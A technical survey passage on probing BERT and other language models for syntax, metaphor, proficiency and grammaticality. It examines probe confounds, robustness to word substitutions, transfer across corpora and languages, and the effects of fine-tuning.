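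This reply defends BERT more convincingly than it defends probe-based explanations. A vector can combine a feature with its usual cues without being faulty, and a probe that reads the combination may be accurate on most texts. But if the classifier responds to a mixture of passive voice and forms of "be", the explanation "because it is in the passive" is only partly true. The editor might rewrite the sentence in the active voice as "The auditors were not writing the proposal that the committee buried" and find that the classifier still marks it as hard to read. The editor would have known this could happen if the explanation had mentioned the mixture.

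The reply also works best for typical sentences, where the feature and its cues agree, so it matters little whether the probe detects the feature or the cues. But people are more likely to ask for an explanation when a classifier's output surprises them, and unusual sentences probably cause a disproportionate number of those surprises.

### Training and testing with cue and feature separated

The most direct solution is to use sentences in which the cue no longer predicts the feature, both to train the probe and to test it. Maudslay and Cotterell recommend this for meaning and syntax, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* recommends training on controlled sentences with more distant and more deeply nested links. For the passive and "be", the dataset would need equal numbers of four kinds of sentence:

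| | With a form of "be" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "The proposal was rejected" | "The proposal got rejected" |
| Active | "The auditors were rejecting the proposal" | "The auditors rejected the proposal" |

A probe that detects only "be" would be right exactly half the time. The researcher could train one probe on ordinary sentences and another on these, then test both on new sentences of all four kinds. If the ordinary probe does well, it was not relying on "be". If only the other probe does well, the vectors encode the voice, but the ordinary probe was relying on "be" and the researcher should replace that probe. If both fail, there is no evidence that a probe of this kind can read the voice from these vectors.

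Success would still rule out only the cues the researcher had thought of. In the table, both passives begin with "the proposal" and both actives with "the auditors", so the full dataset would also need sentences like "The auditors were rejected". It should also vary the verbs, although swapping in synonyms alone is not enough to separate the voice from "be". The researcher would also need the usual controls for what the probe learns by itself.

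Balanced sentences don't solve every problem when researchers compare models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) points out that some models have better vectors overall, which can raise both their probe scores and their scores on grammar tests. It therefore adds a control probe whose task depends on the quality of the vectors but not on syntax. If the control probe also predicts a model's grammar scores, a syntax probe's ability to predict them may have little to do with syntax.

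## Does the reading survive changes of wording?

Replacing "written" with "drafted" in a passive sentence leaves it passive, so a probe for the passive should give the same output for both versions. La Malfa and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on features of the parse tree. They found that changing one or two words often ruined the probes' output, and concluded that "emergent syntactic representations in neural networks are brittle". Their results are good evidence that the probes were brittle, but much weaker evidence that BERT's embeddings are.

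### Two definitions of a robust representation

The usual definition of robustness comes from research on images, where a robust classifier keeps its output when the pixel values change slightly. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this definition covers too few linguistic phenomena. A small numerical change to a word's vector doesn't correspond to any change a writer could make. La Malfa and colleagues therefore compare a sentence s with a version s′ that swaps some words for others of the same part of speech.

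Let h(s) stand for the vectors of the sentence s. By their first definition, an embedding is ε-robust if, for every such pair,

dist(h(s), h(s′)) < ε

where dist is a measure of distance between vectors. Syntax plays a part here only in the choice of sentences. A model that gave every sentence the same vectors would meet this definition perfectly, and BERT shouldn't meet it too well, because its vectors also have to distinguish one word from another.

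Their second definition brings in probes. An embedding is syntactically robust if, for every probing task i,

dist(h(s), h(s′)) < ε ⟹ Lᵢ(fᵢ(h(s)), fᵢ(h(s′))) < τᵢ

Here fᵢ is the probe for task i, Lᵢ is how much worse the probe does on the changed sentence, and τᵢ is the largest acceptable loss. If the vectors of the two sentences are close, the probes should do about equally well on both. This condition is closer to what a probe-based explanation needs, but it depends on the probes as well as the embedding, so the same vectors can pass with one probe and fail with another.

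### How the test worked

The researchers used four tasks: predicting the distance between each pair of words in the parse tree, labelling parts of speech, finding the top word of the tree, and estimating the tree's depth. They took sentences from six English corpora that differ in register and cut them to 20 words. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with GloVe and Word2Vec, which give each word the same vector in every context. Each probe was a three-layer neural network with about 10 million parameters.

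They tested each sentence as follows.

1. Replace a set number of randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Do this several times to get several candidates.
2. Parse the original and the candidates with Stanza, an automatic parser, and measure how far each candidate's tree differs from the original tree.
3. Keep a candidate that changes many words but alters the tree little.
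4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, and record the version that lowers the probe's score the most.

The final result is the average of these largest losses over all sentences. The table gives the losses when at most two words changed, and its last column shows how similar the vectors of the two versions were.

| Vectors | UUAS | Top word (accuracy) | Tree depth (accuracy) | Part-of-speech labels lost | Cosine similarity |
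|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.27 | 6.5 | 0.94 |
| Word2Vec | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.26 | 6.8 | 0.92 |
| BERT, last layer | −0.16 | −0.50 | −0.35 | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| BERT, ninth layer from the end | −0.28 | −0.61 | −0.33 | 3.5 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | −0.18 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 4.1 | 0.98 |

With BERT's last layer, the share of sentences in which the probe found the top word fell by 50 percentage points, although the vectors hardly changed. Allowing two or three changed words instead of one added little to the drop. The researchers conclude that BERT's representations are as brittle as those of GloVe and Word2Vec.

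That conclusion doesn't fit the part-of-speech results, where BERT lost about half as many labels as GloVe. The losses are also absolute, so a probe that starts with a higher score can lose more, and the researchers report the largest losses on the corpora where the probes had done best. The table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the embeddings by brittleness. High cosine similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because RoBERTa's was still 0.95 when the researchers inserted random words instead of synonyms.

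### Were the new sentences still grammatical?

The test assumes that the synonyms leave the parse tree intact. Many do, even when the result is odd, as in "Can't anyone service you?" for "Can't anyone help you?". Others change it. "Environment Canada spokeswoman Sujata Raisinghani told CBC News" became "surround Canada spokeswoman Sujata Raisinghani told CBC News", which most readers would at first take for a command. "Drs. Ali work wonders" became "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", which has no verb. If a probe doesn't recover the original tree from such a sentence, that isn't necessarily an error.

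These examples come from a list of the most disruptive substitutions, which change up to three words, and Stanza measured little change on average. But the test keeps whichever version lowers the probe's performance most, so broken sentences probably affect the results disproportionately.

The parser check is also weaker than it seems. In the printed algorithm, a new candidate replaces the current one only if it changes more words and alters the tree less. Once a candidate has changed two words, the maximum, no later candidate can replace it, even one that fits the original tree much better. Unless the code differs from the printed version, the parser often had no influence on the choice.

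Replacing a word with another of the same part of speech can make a sentence ungrammatical. Arps and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 39 English nonsense sentences. The annotators accepted 78% of those in which each new word suited its grammatical position, but only 36% of those made with an older method that ignores grammatical relations. WordNet synonyms probably do better than arbitrary words of the same part of speech, but La Malfa and colleagues checked their sentences only with the parser.

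They also tried two other kinds of replacement, words that the language model GPT-2 predicted from the context and random English words. These are the results for BERT's last layer, again with at most two changes:

| Replacement | UUAS | Top word (accuracy) | Part-of-speech labels lost | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | −0.16 | −0.50 | 3.1 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 predictions | −0.18 | −0.55 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
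| Random words | −0.18 | −0.55 | 3.1 | 0.74 |

Random words hurt the probes' performance hardly more than synonyms did, although random words often destroy the grammar and so should do much more damage than synonyms that preserve it. Either many of the synonyms also broke the grammar, or the probes failed on almost any unfamiliar wording, whether or not the syntax had changed. The comparison may be inexact, because the paper describes the probes in the random-word test as linear.

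### The worst case and the typical case

Keeping the most damaging version of each sentence makes failures look much more common than they are. Suppose a probe finds the right top word in 90% of reworded sentences, and a researcher tries ten versions of each sentence. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one version fails is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The researcher would report a failure for 65% of the sentences, although the probe is right nine times out of ten. A probe can therefore lose 50 points in the worst case and still usually be right when the wording changes.

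The probe's worst-case performance is the right measure if someone may choose words to mislead it. But an editor who wants to know why a classifier marked an ordinary sentence as hard to read needs to know how well the probe does on typical sentences. Searching for the worst case could still help with that sentence, because it would show which words the probe depends on.

Arps and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of the typical loss. They replaced about 38% of the words in the English test set, which is far more than two words in a long sentence, but chose the replacements at random rather than searching for the most harmful ones. Their small linear probe on multilingual BERT lost only 3.8 points when they moved from real sentences to carefully made nonsense. It lost another 4.4, a larger drop, when they made the substitution less careful by matching only the parts of speech.

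The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, including the layer, the version of BERT and the score. But a small linear probe probably couldn't keep 95% of its score after so many substitutions if BERT's encoding of syntax collapsed whenever a word changed.

### Why the order of the distances hardly changed

One measure in La Malfa and colleagues' own results, however, suggests that the reading does survive changes of wording. With BERT's last layer, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree fell by only 0.003. The probe still ranked the pairs of words, from closest to most distant, in nearly the same order.

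The researchers give two reasons for distrusting this measure. They show two clearly different four-word trees whose distances have a correlation of 0.65, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct tree. They also found that the substitutions shifted the predicted distances towards negative values, even though the correlation stayed high. The size of the shift varied from word to word, so no simple correction could restore the original distances.

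The first reason shows that the measure is lenient, but even a lenient measure should have fallen by more than 0.003 if the trees had collapsed. The second reason counts against the probes more than against the embeddings. In Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a distance is the square of a length and can't be negative, so a probe that outputs negative values isn't computing distances.

The stable correlation doesn't prove that the embeddings are robust either. Hewitt and Manning's method builds a tree using only the order of the distances, so if that order hadn't changed, neither would a tree built this way. But UUAS fell. Perhaps the order changed mainly among the closest pairs, which determine the links but make up a small part of the correlation, or perhaps La Malfa and colleagues' score depends on the size of the distances. A probe could also keep a high correlation by predicting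 typical distances for each position, since in Maudslay and Cotterell's experiment a method that ignored the words came close to BERT on rank correlation.

### Signs that the probe was at fault

The clearest evidence against the probes comes from GloVe. A GloVe vector depends only on the word itself, so changing two words in a sentence leaves the vectors of all the others unchanged. Yet the part-of-speech probe labeled an average of 6.5 fewer words correctly after the change. At most two of these errors can be on the changed words, and the other four or five are on words whose vectors stayed the same, so the embedding can't have caused them. The probe must have used the vectors of other words to label each word, and failed when those words were unfamiliar.

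The BERT probes had the same design, so some of their losses probably have the same cause. It is impossible to say how many, because changing one word in BERT's input also changes the vectors of its neighbours.

The size of the probes makes this explanation more plausible. They have about 200 times as many parameters as Hewitt and Manning's 64-dimensional probe for the smaller BERT model, which has 64 × 768 = 49,152. That is about 600 parameters for each of the 16,622 sentences in the English Web Treebank, one of the six corpora. A probe that large can learn many accidental patterns, and the researchers' early stopping only partly prevents this. They acknowledge that overfitted probes account for some of the fragility. They also repeated the experiments with linear probes, but released those results only with their code.

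### What happened during sentiment training

La Malfa and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. This time they let BERT's weights change, and at each stage they trained a probe to reconstruct parse trees. The probe's scores fell as fine-tuning went on but did not collapse, even when training continued long after BERT had begun to overfit the reviews.

The sentiment classifier's accuracy did not reveal the decline in the syntax scores. A researcher explaining a fine-tuned classifier therefore can't assume from good accuracy that the model's encoding of syntax is intact. But the experiment used only one sentiment dataset, and the same doubts about large probes apply.

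### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study or published a reply to it. Graichen and colleagues reviewed research up to July 2025 and concluded that transformer models encode a nontrivial amount of syntax. They also noted that earlier reviews found these models sensitive to word choice.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured a related effect with small linear probes. They trained structural probes on newspaper text and scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately. For each relation, they calculated how varied its heads were:

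H = − Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often the word x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of the words x and y, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with a similarity of 0, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is only 0.15 bits, because the probe has less variety to handle.

After allowing for the distance between the words, the share of links that the probe recovered fell by about 8 percentage points with each additional bit. The effect held for BERT, its 2024 successor ModernBERT and three other models. The link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was written", was among the easiest to recover. Links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", were among the hardest. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that models may learn the easiest relations by detecting short, fixed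 sequences of words.

They conclude that the models identify relations through specific words rather than abstract syntax. This supports a weaker version of La Malfa and colleagues' claim, since it shows that vocabulary matters even to a small probe. But the study compares different relations, not the same sentence before and after a change. Relations with varied heads may be harder for other reasons, and the probe could again be what fails to generalise. The finding is also consistent with the result in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that the predictability of individual words hardly affects accuracy, because a word can be unexpected in its sentence and still be a typical head.

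### Telling a brittle probe from a brittle embedding

A researcher can train a new probe on both original and reworded sentences, then test it on words absent from the training data. For the passive, the training sentences might use "written", "drafted" and "approved", and the test sentences "leaked" and "shelved". If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the embeddings encode voice consistently and the old probe was brittle. If the new probe also fails, the embeddings are the more likely cause, although a different type of probe might still succeed.

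Comparing probes of different sizes provides another check. If a linear probe stays accurate on new wording and a large network doesn't, the network has overfitted. If both get worse at the same rate, overfitting is a less likely explanation. Haller and colleagues found the second pattern when they probed a Llama model for whether statements were true. As the statements became less like ordinary text, the scores of linear and non-linear probes fell at similar rates, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46. When they asked the model directly whether each statement was true, which requires no probe, its score fell even faster, with a slope of −0.64. This is good evidence that the probes were not the main problem, but it applies only to truth in large language models, not to syntax in BERT.

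Both checks need sentences that are known to be correct, and minimal pairs are the easiest to verify by hand. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The auditors had rejected the managers" and "The auditors were rejected by the managers". The probe's score should change much more when the voice changes than when only a verb does.

Such differences can be small. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained structural probes on web text and then applied them, without further training, to matched sentences with different question structures. Changing the structure shifted the predicted distance between two words, initially 2 to 3, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5. If swapping in a synonym shifted the distance by as much, nobody could tell from the probe which change had occurred.

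For some features, a probe can be compared with the model's own predictions. The BLiMP benchmark contains pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a good model should assign the first a higher probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared this test with a probe that scores each sentence for grammaticality. Depending on the model, the probe was from 13.4% worse to 6.9% better at picking the correct sentence, and it did best with large models. When the model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability but the probe doesn't give it a higher score, the model has information that the probe missed. This comparison doesn't work for the passive, because active and passive sentences are both grammatical. The editor would have to rely on retraining, probes of different sizes and hand-checked pairs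 instead.

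## Does the reading carry over to other texts and languages?

Moving from news reports to workplace chat, or from English to French, changes more than rewording a sentence does. The vocabulary and topics change, and often the labelling rules do too. If an editor trains a probe for the passive on one collection of texts and uses it to explain a classifier's decisions about another, the probe has to work despite these changes. In experiments so far, probes often worked well in other languages if the labels followed the same rules, but they did much worse on data that other people had collected and labelled.

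### Neuron 221

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single collection of texts can mislead. The researchers wanted to know what individual neurons in BERT's last layer respond to, where a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in the CLS vector of the original BERT-base. They sorted the sentences of a corpus by a neuron's value and read the ten with the highest values.

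The top Quora questions for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels described someone taking out an object, as in "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat". Anyone who looked at only one corpus would have formed a plausible but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

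Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of the random selections. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Random directions in the vector space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a direction has a special role in BERT.

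The researchers' main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space. The top ten sentences in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that resemble one another, and these neighbours differ between corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could encode a concept, which for the passive would work as follows:

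- If the passive is a global concept, there is a direction along which passives become more frequent in news, chat and novels alike.
- If it is a dataset-level concept, there is such a direction for news, but it means nothing in the region that chat occupies.
- If it is a local concept, passives form clusters, but they don't become more frequent in any direction.

To look for global directions, the researchers divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within one corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, but only 1.9% passed in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, because a random order of five groups passes 1.7% of the time in one corpus and practically never in all four. Some directions are global, but most of those that look meaningful in one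 corpus are not global.

"Was" is among the words with the most global directions, as its frequency changed steadily along 97 neurons in all four corpora. A probe for the passive that detects only "was" may therefore detect it reliably in new corpora too, and so appear to detect the passive. The error would show only in texts such as the invented workplace chat, where "be" is no longer a good cue to the passive.

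None of this tests a trained probe. The researchers chose their directions without labels and interpreted them from ten extreme sentences out of tens or hundreds of thousands. A probe's direction comes from labelled examples of both classes, and its score also covers ordinary sentences. The illusion is a good reason to test probes on several corpora, but it doesn't imply that they will fail.

### Subjects and objects in 24 languages

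Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) ran one of the most successful transfer tests in *Deep Subjecthood*. For each of 24 languages, they took multilingual BERT's vectors for 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects from sentences that have both, like "The dog chased the lawyer", and trained a small neural network (a probe) to tell them apart. They then applied each probe to the other languages without further training.

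At layer 10, accuracy averaged 82.6% across all language pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs exceeded 90%, which most probes reached in their own language at their best layers. Memorised English words can hardly explain why a probe trained on Finnish works in English. Treating any noun before the verb as the subject would also help little in languages like Hindi and Basque, where the subject and object usually both come before the verb.

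The researchers also tested the probes on subjects of verbs without an object, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer laughed", which were missing from the training data. Most languages treat these nouns like any other subject. Basque marks them like objects, and Hindi and Urdu do so in some constructions. Probes trained on these three languages labelled such nouns "object" more often than the other probes did, even when tested on other languages. They must have learned this tendency from the vectors of ordinary subjects and objects. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is noisy, since Basque is the only one of the 24 languages that follows this system throughout.

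However, what carried over reflected more than grammatical role. Among nouns with the same role, animacy raised the probability of the label "subject" by 16%, and a case ending typical of subjects raised it by 15%. The probes gave ambiguous outputs for passives such as "The lawyer was chased by a cat", where the grammatical subject doesn't do the chasing. Papadimitriou and colleagues see this as support for linguists who regard subjecthood as a matter of degree that depends partly on who acts and what the sentence is about.

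Transfer between languages therefore rules out reliance on cues specific to one language, but not on cues that languages share. Subjects tend to be animate in both Finnish and English, so a probe that partly detects animacy will carry over. Such a probe might well fail to recognise "proposal" as the subject in the editor's sentence, where it is inanimate and the verb is passive.

### Metaphor in new languages and new datasets

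In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) compared a change of language with a change of dataset for the same feature, metaphor. For example, "won" is a metaphor in "We won the argument" but not in "The Allies won the war". The researchers trained edge probes to make this distinction on four English datasets. One of these, LCC, also has Spanish, Russian and Farsi versions. Half of the examples in each dataset and each version are metaphors.

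Their fairest comparison used XLM-R, a multilingual model related to BERT. Every probe was trained on 3,838 examples and tested on the same data, the English part of LCC.

| Training examples | Accuracy on LCC English |
|---|---|
| LCC, English | 82.3% |
| LCC, Russian | 78.0% |
| LCC, Spanish | 78.0% |
| LCC, Farsi | 77.3% |
| VUA, several word classes, English | 68.6% |
| VUA, verbs only, English | 67.2% |
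| TroFi, English | 60.5% |

Farsi examples from LCC were more useful than English examples from any other dataset. Changing the language lowered scores by 4 or 5 points, while changing the dataset lowered them by 14 to 22.

The English BERT gave similar results. On LCC, a probe trained on the same dataset scored 84.3%, while probes trained on the other datasets scored between 62.0% and 70.4%. Moving between the two versions of VUA, which share their texts and guidelines, lowered the score by only 3 to 5 points. Every probe did better than one trained on a BERT with random weights, so at least some of what the probes detect generalizes across datasets. Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to inconsistencies between the datasets, which use different definitions of metaphor and cover different word classes. TroFi, for example, contains only about 50 verbs, all from the *Wall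 Street Journal*.

Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, found a more serious problem. They fine-tuned BERT to identify metaphors, first with the full input and then with part of it hidden. On TroFi, BERT scored 75.8 with the full sentence and 74.4 with the verb masked, so it rarely needed the word it was supposed to judge. On LCC, it scored 86.1 with the full sentence and 79.8 with the word alone. The score for the word alone was still 78.5 when none of the test words had appeared in training.

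A classifier can use context as a shortcut on TroFi and the word itself as a shortcut on LCC. These experiments used fine-tuned classifiers, but a probe learns from the same labels and could pick up the same shortcuts. A probe that did so on one dataset would fail on the other, whether or not BERT encodes metaphor.

The shortcut in LCC also makes the good results across languages less impressive. Aghazadeh and colleagues point out that writers in all four languages use the word for "tool" as a metaphor. If LCC usually labels such words as metaphors, a probe could learn this from Russian examples and apply it in English without comparing the word's basic meaning with its context.

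Better data would reduce this risk. Boisson and colleagues took metaphors from a fully annotated corpus and, wherever possible, chose literal examples of the same words. When none of the test words appeared in the training data, BERT scored 82.0 on the full sentences and at most 72.4 with part of the input hidden. Transfer to another language would be much more convincing if the probe were trained on data like this.

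### Proficiency in unseen learner corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested a feature of whole texts, the writer's proficiency in a foreign language. They used 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages. Each text had one of five proficiency levels, from A1 for beginners to a top level combining C1 and C2.

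They trained linear and non-linear probes on seven models that turn texts into vectors: Qwen3-Embedding in three sizes, Google's EmbeddingGemma, Multilingual E5-Large, E5-Mistral and Llama-Embed-Nemotron. The models have 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. BERT is not among them, but Multilingual E5-Large has a similar design.

They measured agreement with the human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa:

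κ = 1 − D / D₀

D is the average squared difference between the predicted and the human level, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. D₀ is the expected value of D if the same predictions were assigned to the texts at random. If D is 0.6 and D₀ is 2.0, κ is 1 − 0.6/2.0 = 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random assignment gives 0 on average.

| | Test texts from the training corpora | Test texts from an unseen corpus |
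|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline: length of text, sentences and words | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Probes' lead | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The lead on unseen corpora may be even smaller, because the paper's detailed results average about 0.36, not 0.379. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of particular corpora, such as their language and topics, rather than a general scale of proficiency.

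This is probably right, but the fall from 0.587 exaggerates how much worse the probes became at judging individual texts. The first test mixed all nine corpora, so a probe could score higher by recognising which corpus a text came from. In the Italian corpus, for instance, 775 of 806 texts are at level A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora 373 of 488 are at B2 or above. The paper's counts imply that a program that recognised only the corpus, and always returned its average level, would score about 0.23 on the mixed test and 0 on any single corpus. Kappa scores don't simply add up, but losing this advantage could account for much of the drop.

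The ratings are also inconsistent across corpora. In some they are averages of three raters' judgements, in another they come from 37 judges who compared texts in pairs, and in another they are the level of the student's course. No probe could match all of these perfectly. Even the baseline, which uses only lengths, lost about a quarter of its score.

Some probes did much better than the average. On Multilingual E5-Large, a linear probe scored 0.640 on familiar corpora and 0.520 on unseen ones, both at its best layer. The best probe on familiar corpora, a neural network on the largest Qwen3 model, scored 0.740 there but only 0.473 on unseen corpora. A researcher who chose the probe with the highest score on familiar corpora would therefore have picked the worse of these two for unseen ones.

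### Grammaticality across errors and languages

Two 2026 studies trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both used language models that generate text, not BERT.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made ungrammatical copies of 50,000 English sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the copies, then tested the probes on benchmarks with subtler errors, such as "The cats licked itself". They report the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random grammatical sentence higher than a random ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On BLiMP, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the model.

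Transfer in the opposite direction was almost perfect, with probes trained on BLiMP scoring at least 0.97 on the sentences with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. Both tests used the same models and the same feature, so the lower scores on BLiMP do not necessarily mean that the encoding is fragile. Crude errors are easier to detect, and probes may also learn less from them.

The researchers then tested the English-trained probes on six other languages. The table gives the AUC for the strongest and weakest of the four models.

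| Model | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

These scores are mostly better than those from the probabilities the models assign to sentences. They are good evidence that the encoding is partly shared between languages, but too low for judging single sentences. At a score of 0.70, the probe ranks three in ten sentence pairs in the wrong order.

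Probes trained on the other six languages hardly transferred, with scores between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' representations because it dominates their training data, but they report this test only for Llama-3.2-1B. Differences in the probes' own training data may also explain the result, since the English probe was trained on a large set of artificial errors and the others on benchmarks of very different kinds.

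*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* covers 25 models and uses an even simpler probe, whose direction runs from the average vector of ungrammatical sentences to the average vector of grammatical ones. Probes fitted to one kind of error, such as wrong verb agreement, often detected other kinds too, especially in larger models. With vectors from the end of the sentence, accuracy was on average only 6.6% higher when the probe was fitted to the same kind of error it was tested on.

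How well probes transferred from English to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese depended on the model. In the Llama models, probes trained on English succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the target language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, they succeeded far less often. But the criterion for success was lenient, since a probe only had to be significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5%. Even when trained and tested on the same language, successful probes for languages other than English were right only about 61% of the time.

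### Which changes matter most

The next table shows how much of the probes' lead over guessing remained after each change. The metaphor scores after the change are averages over the three alternative sources of training data.

| Feature | Model | What changed | Before | After | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or object | Multilingual BERT | Language | About 90% | 82.6% | About 80% |
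| Metaphor | XLM-R | Language | 82.3% | 77.8% | 86% |
| Metaphor | XLM-R | Dataset | 82.3% | 65.4% | 48% |
| Metaphor | BERT | Dataset | 84.3% | 67.6% | 51% |
| Proficiency | Seven embedding models | Corpus, usually also language | 0.587 | 0.379 | 65% |

Transfer seems to depend less on the kind of feature than on how consistently it is labelled. Subjecthood is mostly grammatical and metaphor is about meaning, yet both carried over to new languages about equally well. The labels for each followed one set of guidelines in every language, whereas the different metaphor datasets and the learner corpora had no common standard. This conclusion is tentative because it rests mainly on the metaphor study, which compared a change of language with a change of dataset using the same model and test set.

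The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models generally encoded grammaticality more generally, but for proficiency the relatively small Multilingual E5-Large generalized best. None of these studies trained a probe for the passive on BERT's embeddings of one genre and tested it on another, which is the case the editor cares about.

### How large a drop is acceptable?

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for robust encoding, partly because the size of a drop depends on the baseline. The proficiency probes kept 65% of their lead over guessing but only 30% of their lead over text length. For metaphor, the choice of baseline can turn a loss into a gain. In a larger version of the experiment, a probe on XLM-R outperformed a probe on a copy with random weights by 19.8 points on English when both were trained on English, and by 28.1 points when both were trained on Russian. Training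 on Russian made the XLM-R probe less accurate, but the probe on the random copy lost far more accuracy, probably because it could no longer rely on memorised words.

The size of the drop also depends on which scores one compares. In the same experiment, the probe trained on Russian scored 88.4% on Russian and 77.1% on Farsi, a drop of about 11 points. But a probe trained on Farsi scored only 81.0% on the Farsi test, so only about 4 points of the drop came from the change of language and the rest came from a harder test. A probe trained on the new texts is therefore a better baseline, although it may also have learned shortcuts in those texts.

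A general claim about a model could reasonably require that the transferred probe perform nearly as well as a probe trained on the new texts and keep most of its lead over the best simple baseline there. How much counts as "most" is a matter of judgement. Metaphor in XLM-R nearly meets this standard across languages, but it still needs a test against a baseline that receives only the word. Proficiency doesn't meet the standard on average.

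Explaining a single decision calls for a stricter standard. Suppose that 20% of the sentences in a collection are passive, and that the probe labels 95% of passives and 95% of actives correctly. The share of its "passive" outputs that are correct is then

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83%

If the probe's accuracy falls to 85% on both, the share falls to 59%, so about two in five of its "passive" outputs are wrong. Yet the probe has kept 78% of its lead over guessing, about as much as the subjecthood probes did.

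The editor should therefore set a threshold for the probe's accuracy on the texts that need explaining, not for the drop in accuracy between kinds of text. One way is to check by hand 100 chat messages that the probe labels passive. If 90 of them are passive, the true share among all the messages it labels passive is probably between 83% and 94%, and it makes little difference whether the probe did better on news reports.

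## Does the fine-tuned classifier keep and use the feature?

By checking 100 chat messages by hand, the editor can estimate how often the probe is right on chat messages. This check doesn't show whether the classifier uses the feature the probe detects, or whether a probe trained on one version of BERT works on another. Much of BERT's grammatical information survives fine-tuning, but an intervention based on even a perfectly accurate probe can give misleading results, so methods that need no probe are attractive.

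### What survives fine-tuning

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, probed BERT-base before and after fine-tuning it on three tasks: natural language inference on sentence pairs (MNLI), marking the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and dependency parsing. They trained new edge probes on each fine-tuned model, so the scores measure what a new probe can extract, not whether a probe trained on the original BERT would still work. The table gives F1 scores for the original BERT and the change in points for the other models.

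| Feature | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrases | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Dependency relations | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |

Most of the information survived fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on parsing made phrases easier to detect. Merchant and colleagues call the losses comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points either way. That is fair for MNLI, except for phrases, but not for SQuAD. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the score on dependency relations fell 2.4 points, from 95.4 to 93.0, which increased the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half.

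They also compared the vectors without a probe. For each model, they calculated how similar the vectors of 5,000 tokens were to one another, then correlated the results from the two models. At the second-to-last layer, the MNLI model still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original BERT, and the lower layers had changed very little. The vectors changed more for sentences from the fine-tuning task than for sentences from Wikipedia. The probes' sentences came from other collections, so the losses on texts like the fine-tuning data could be larger than those in the table.

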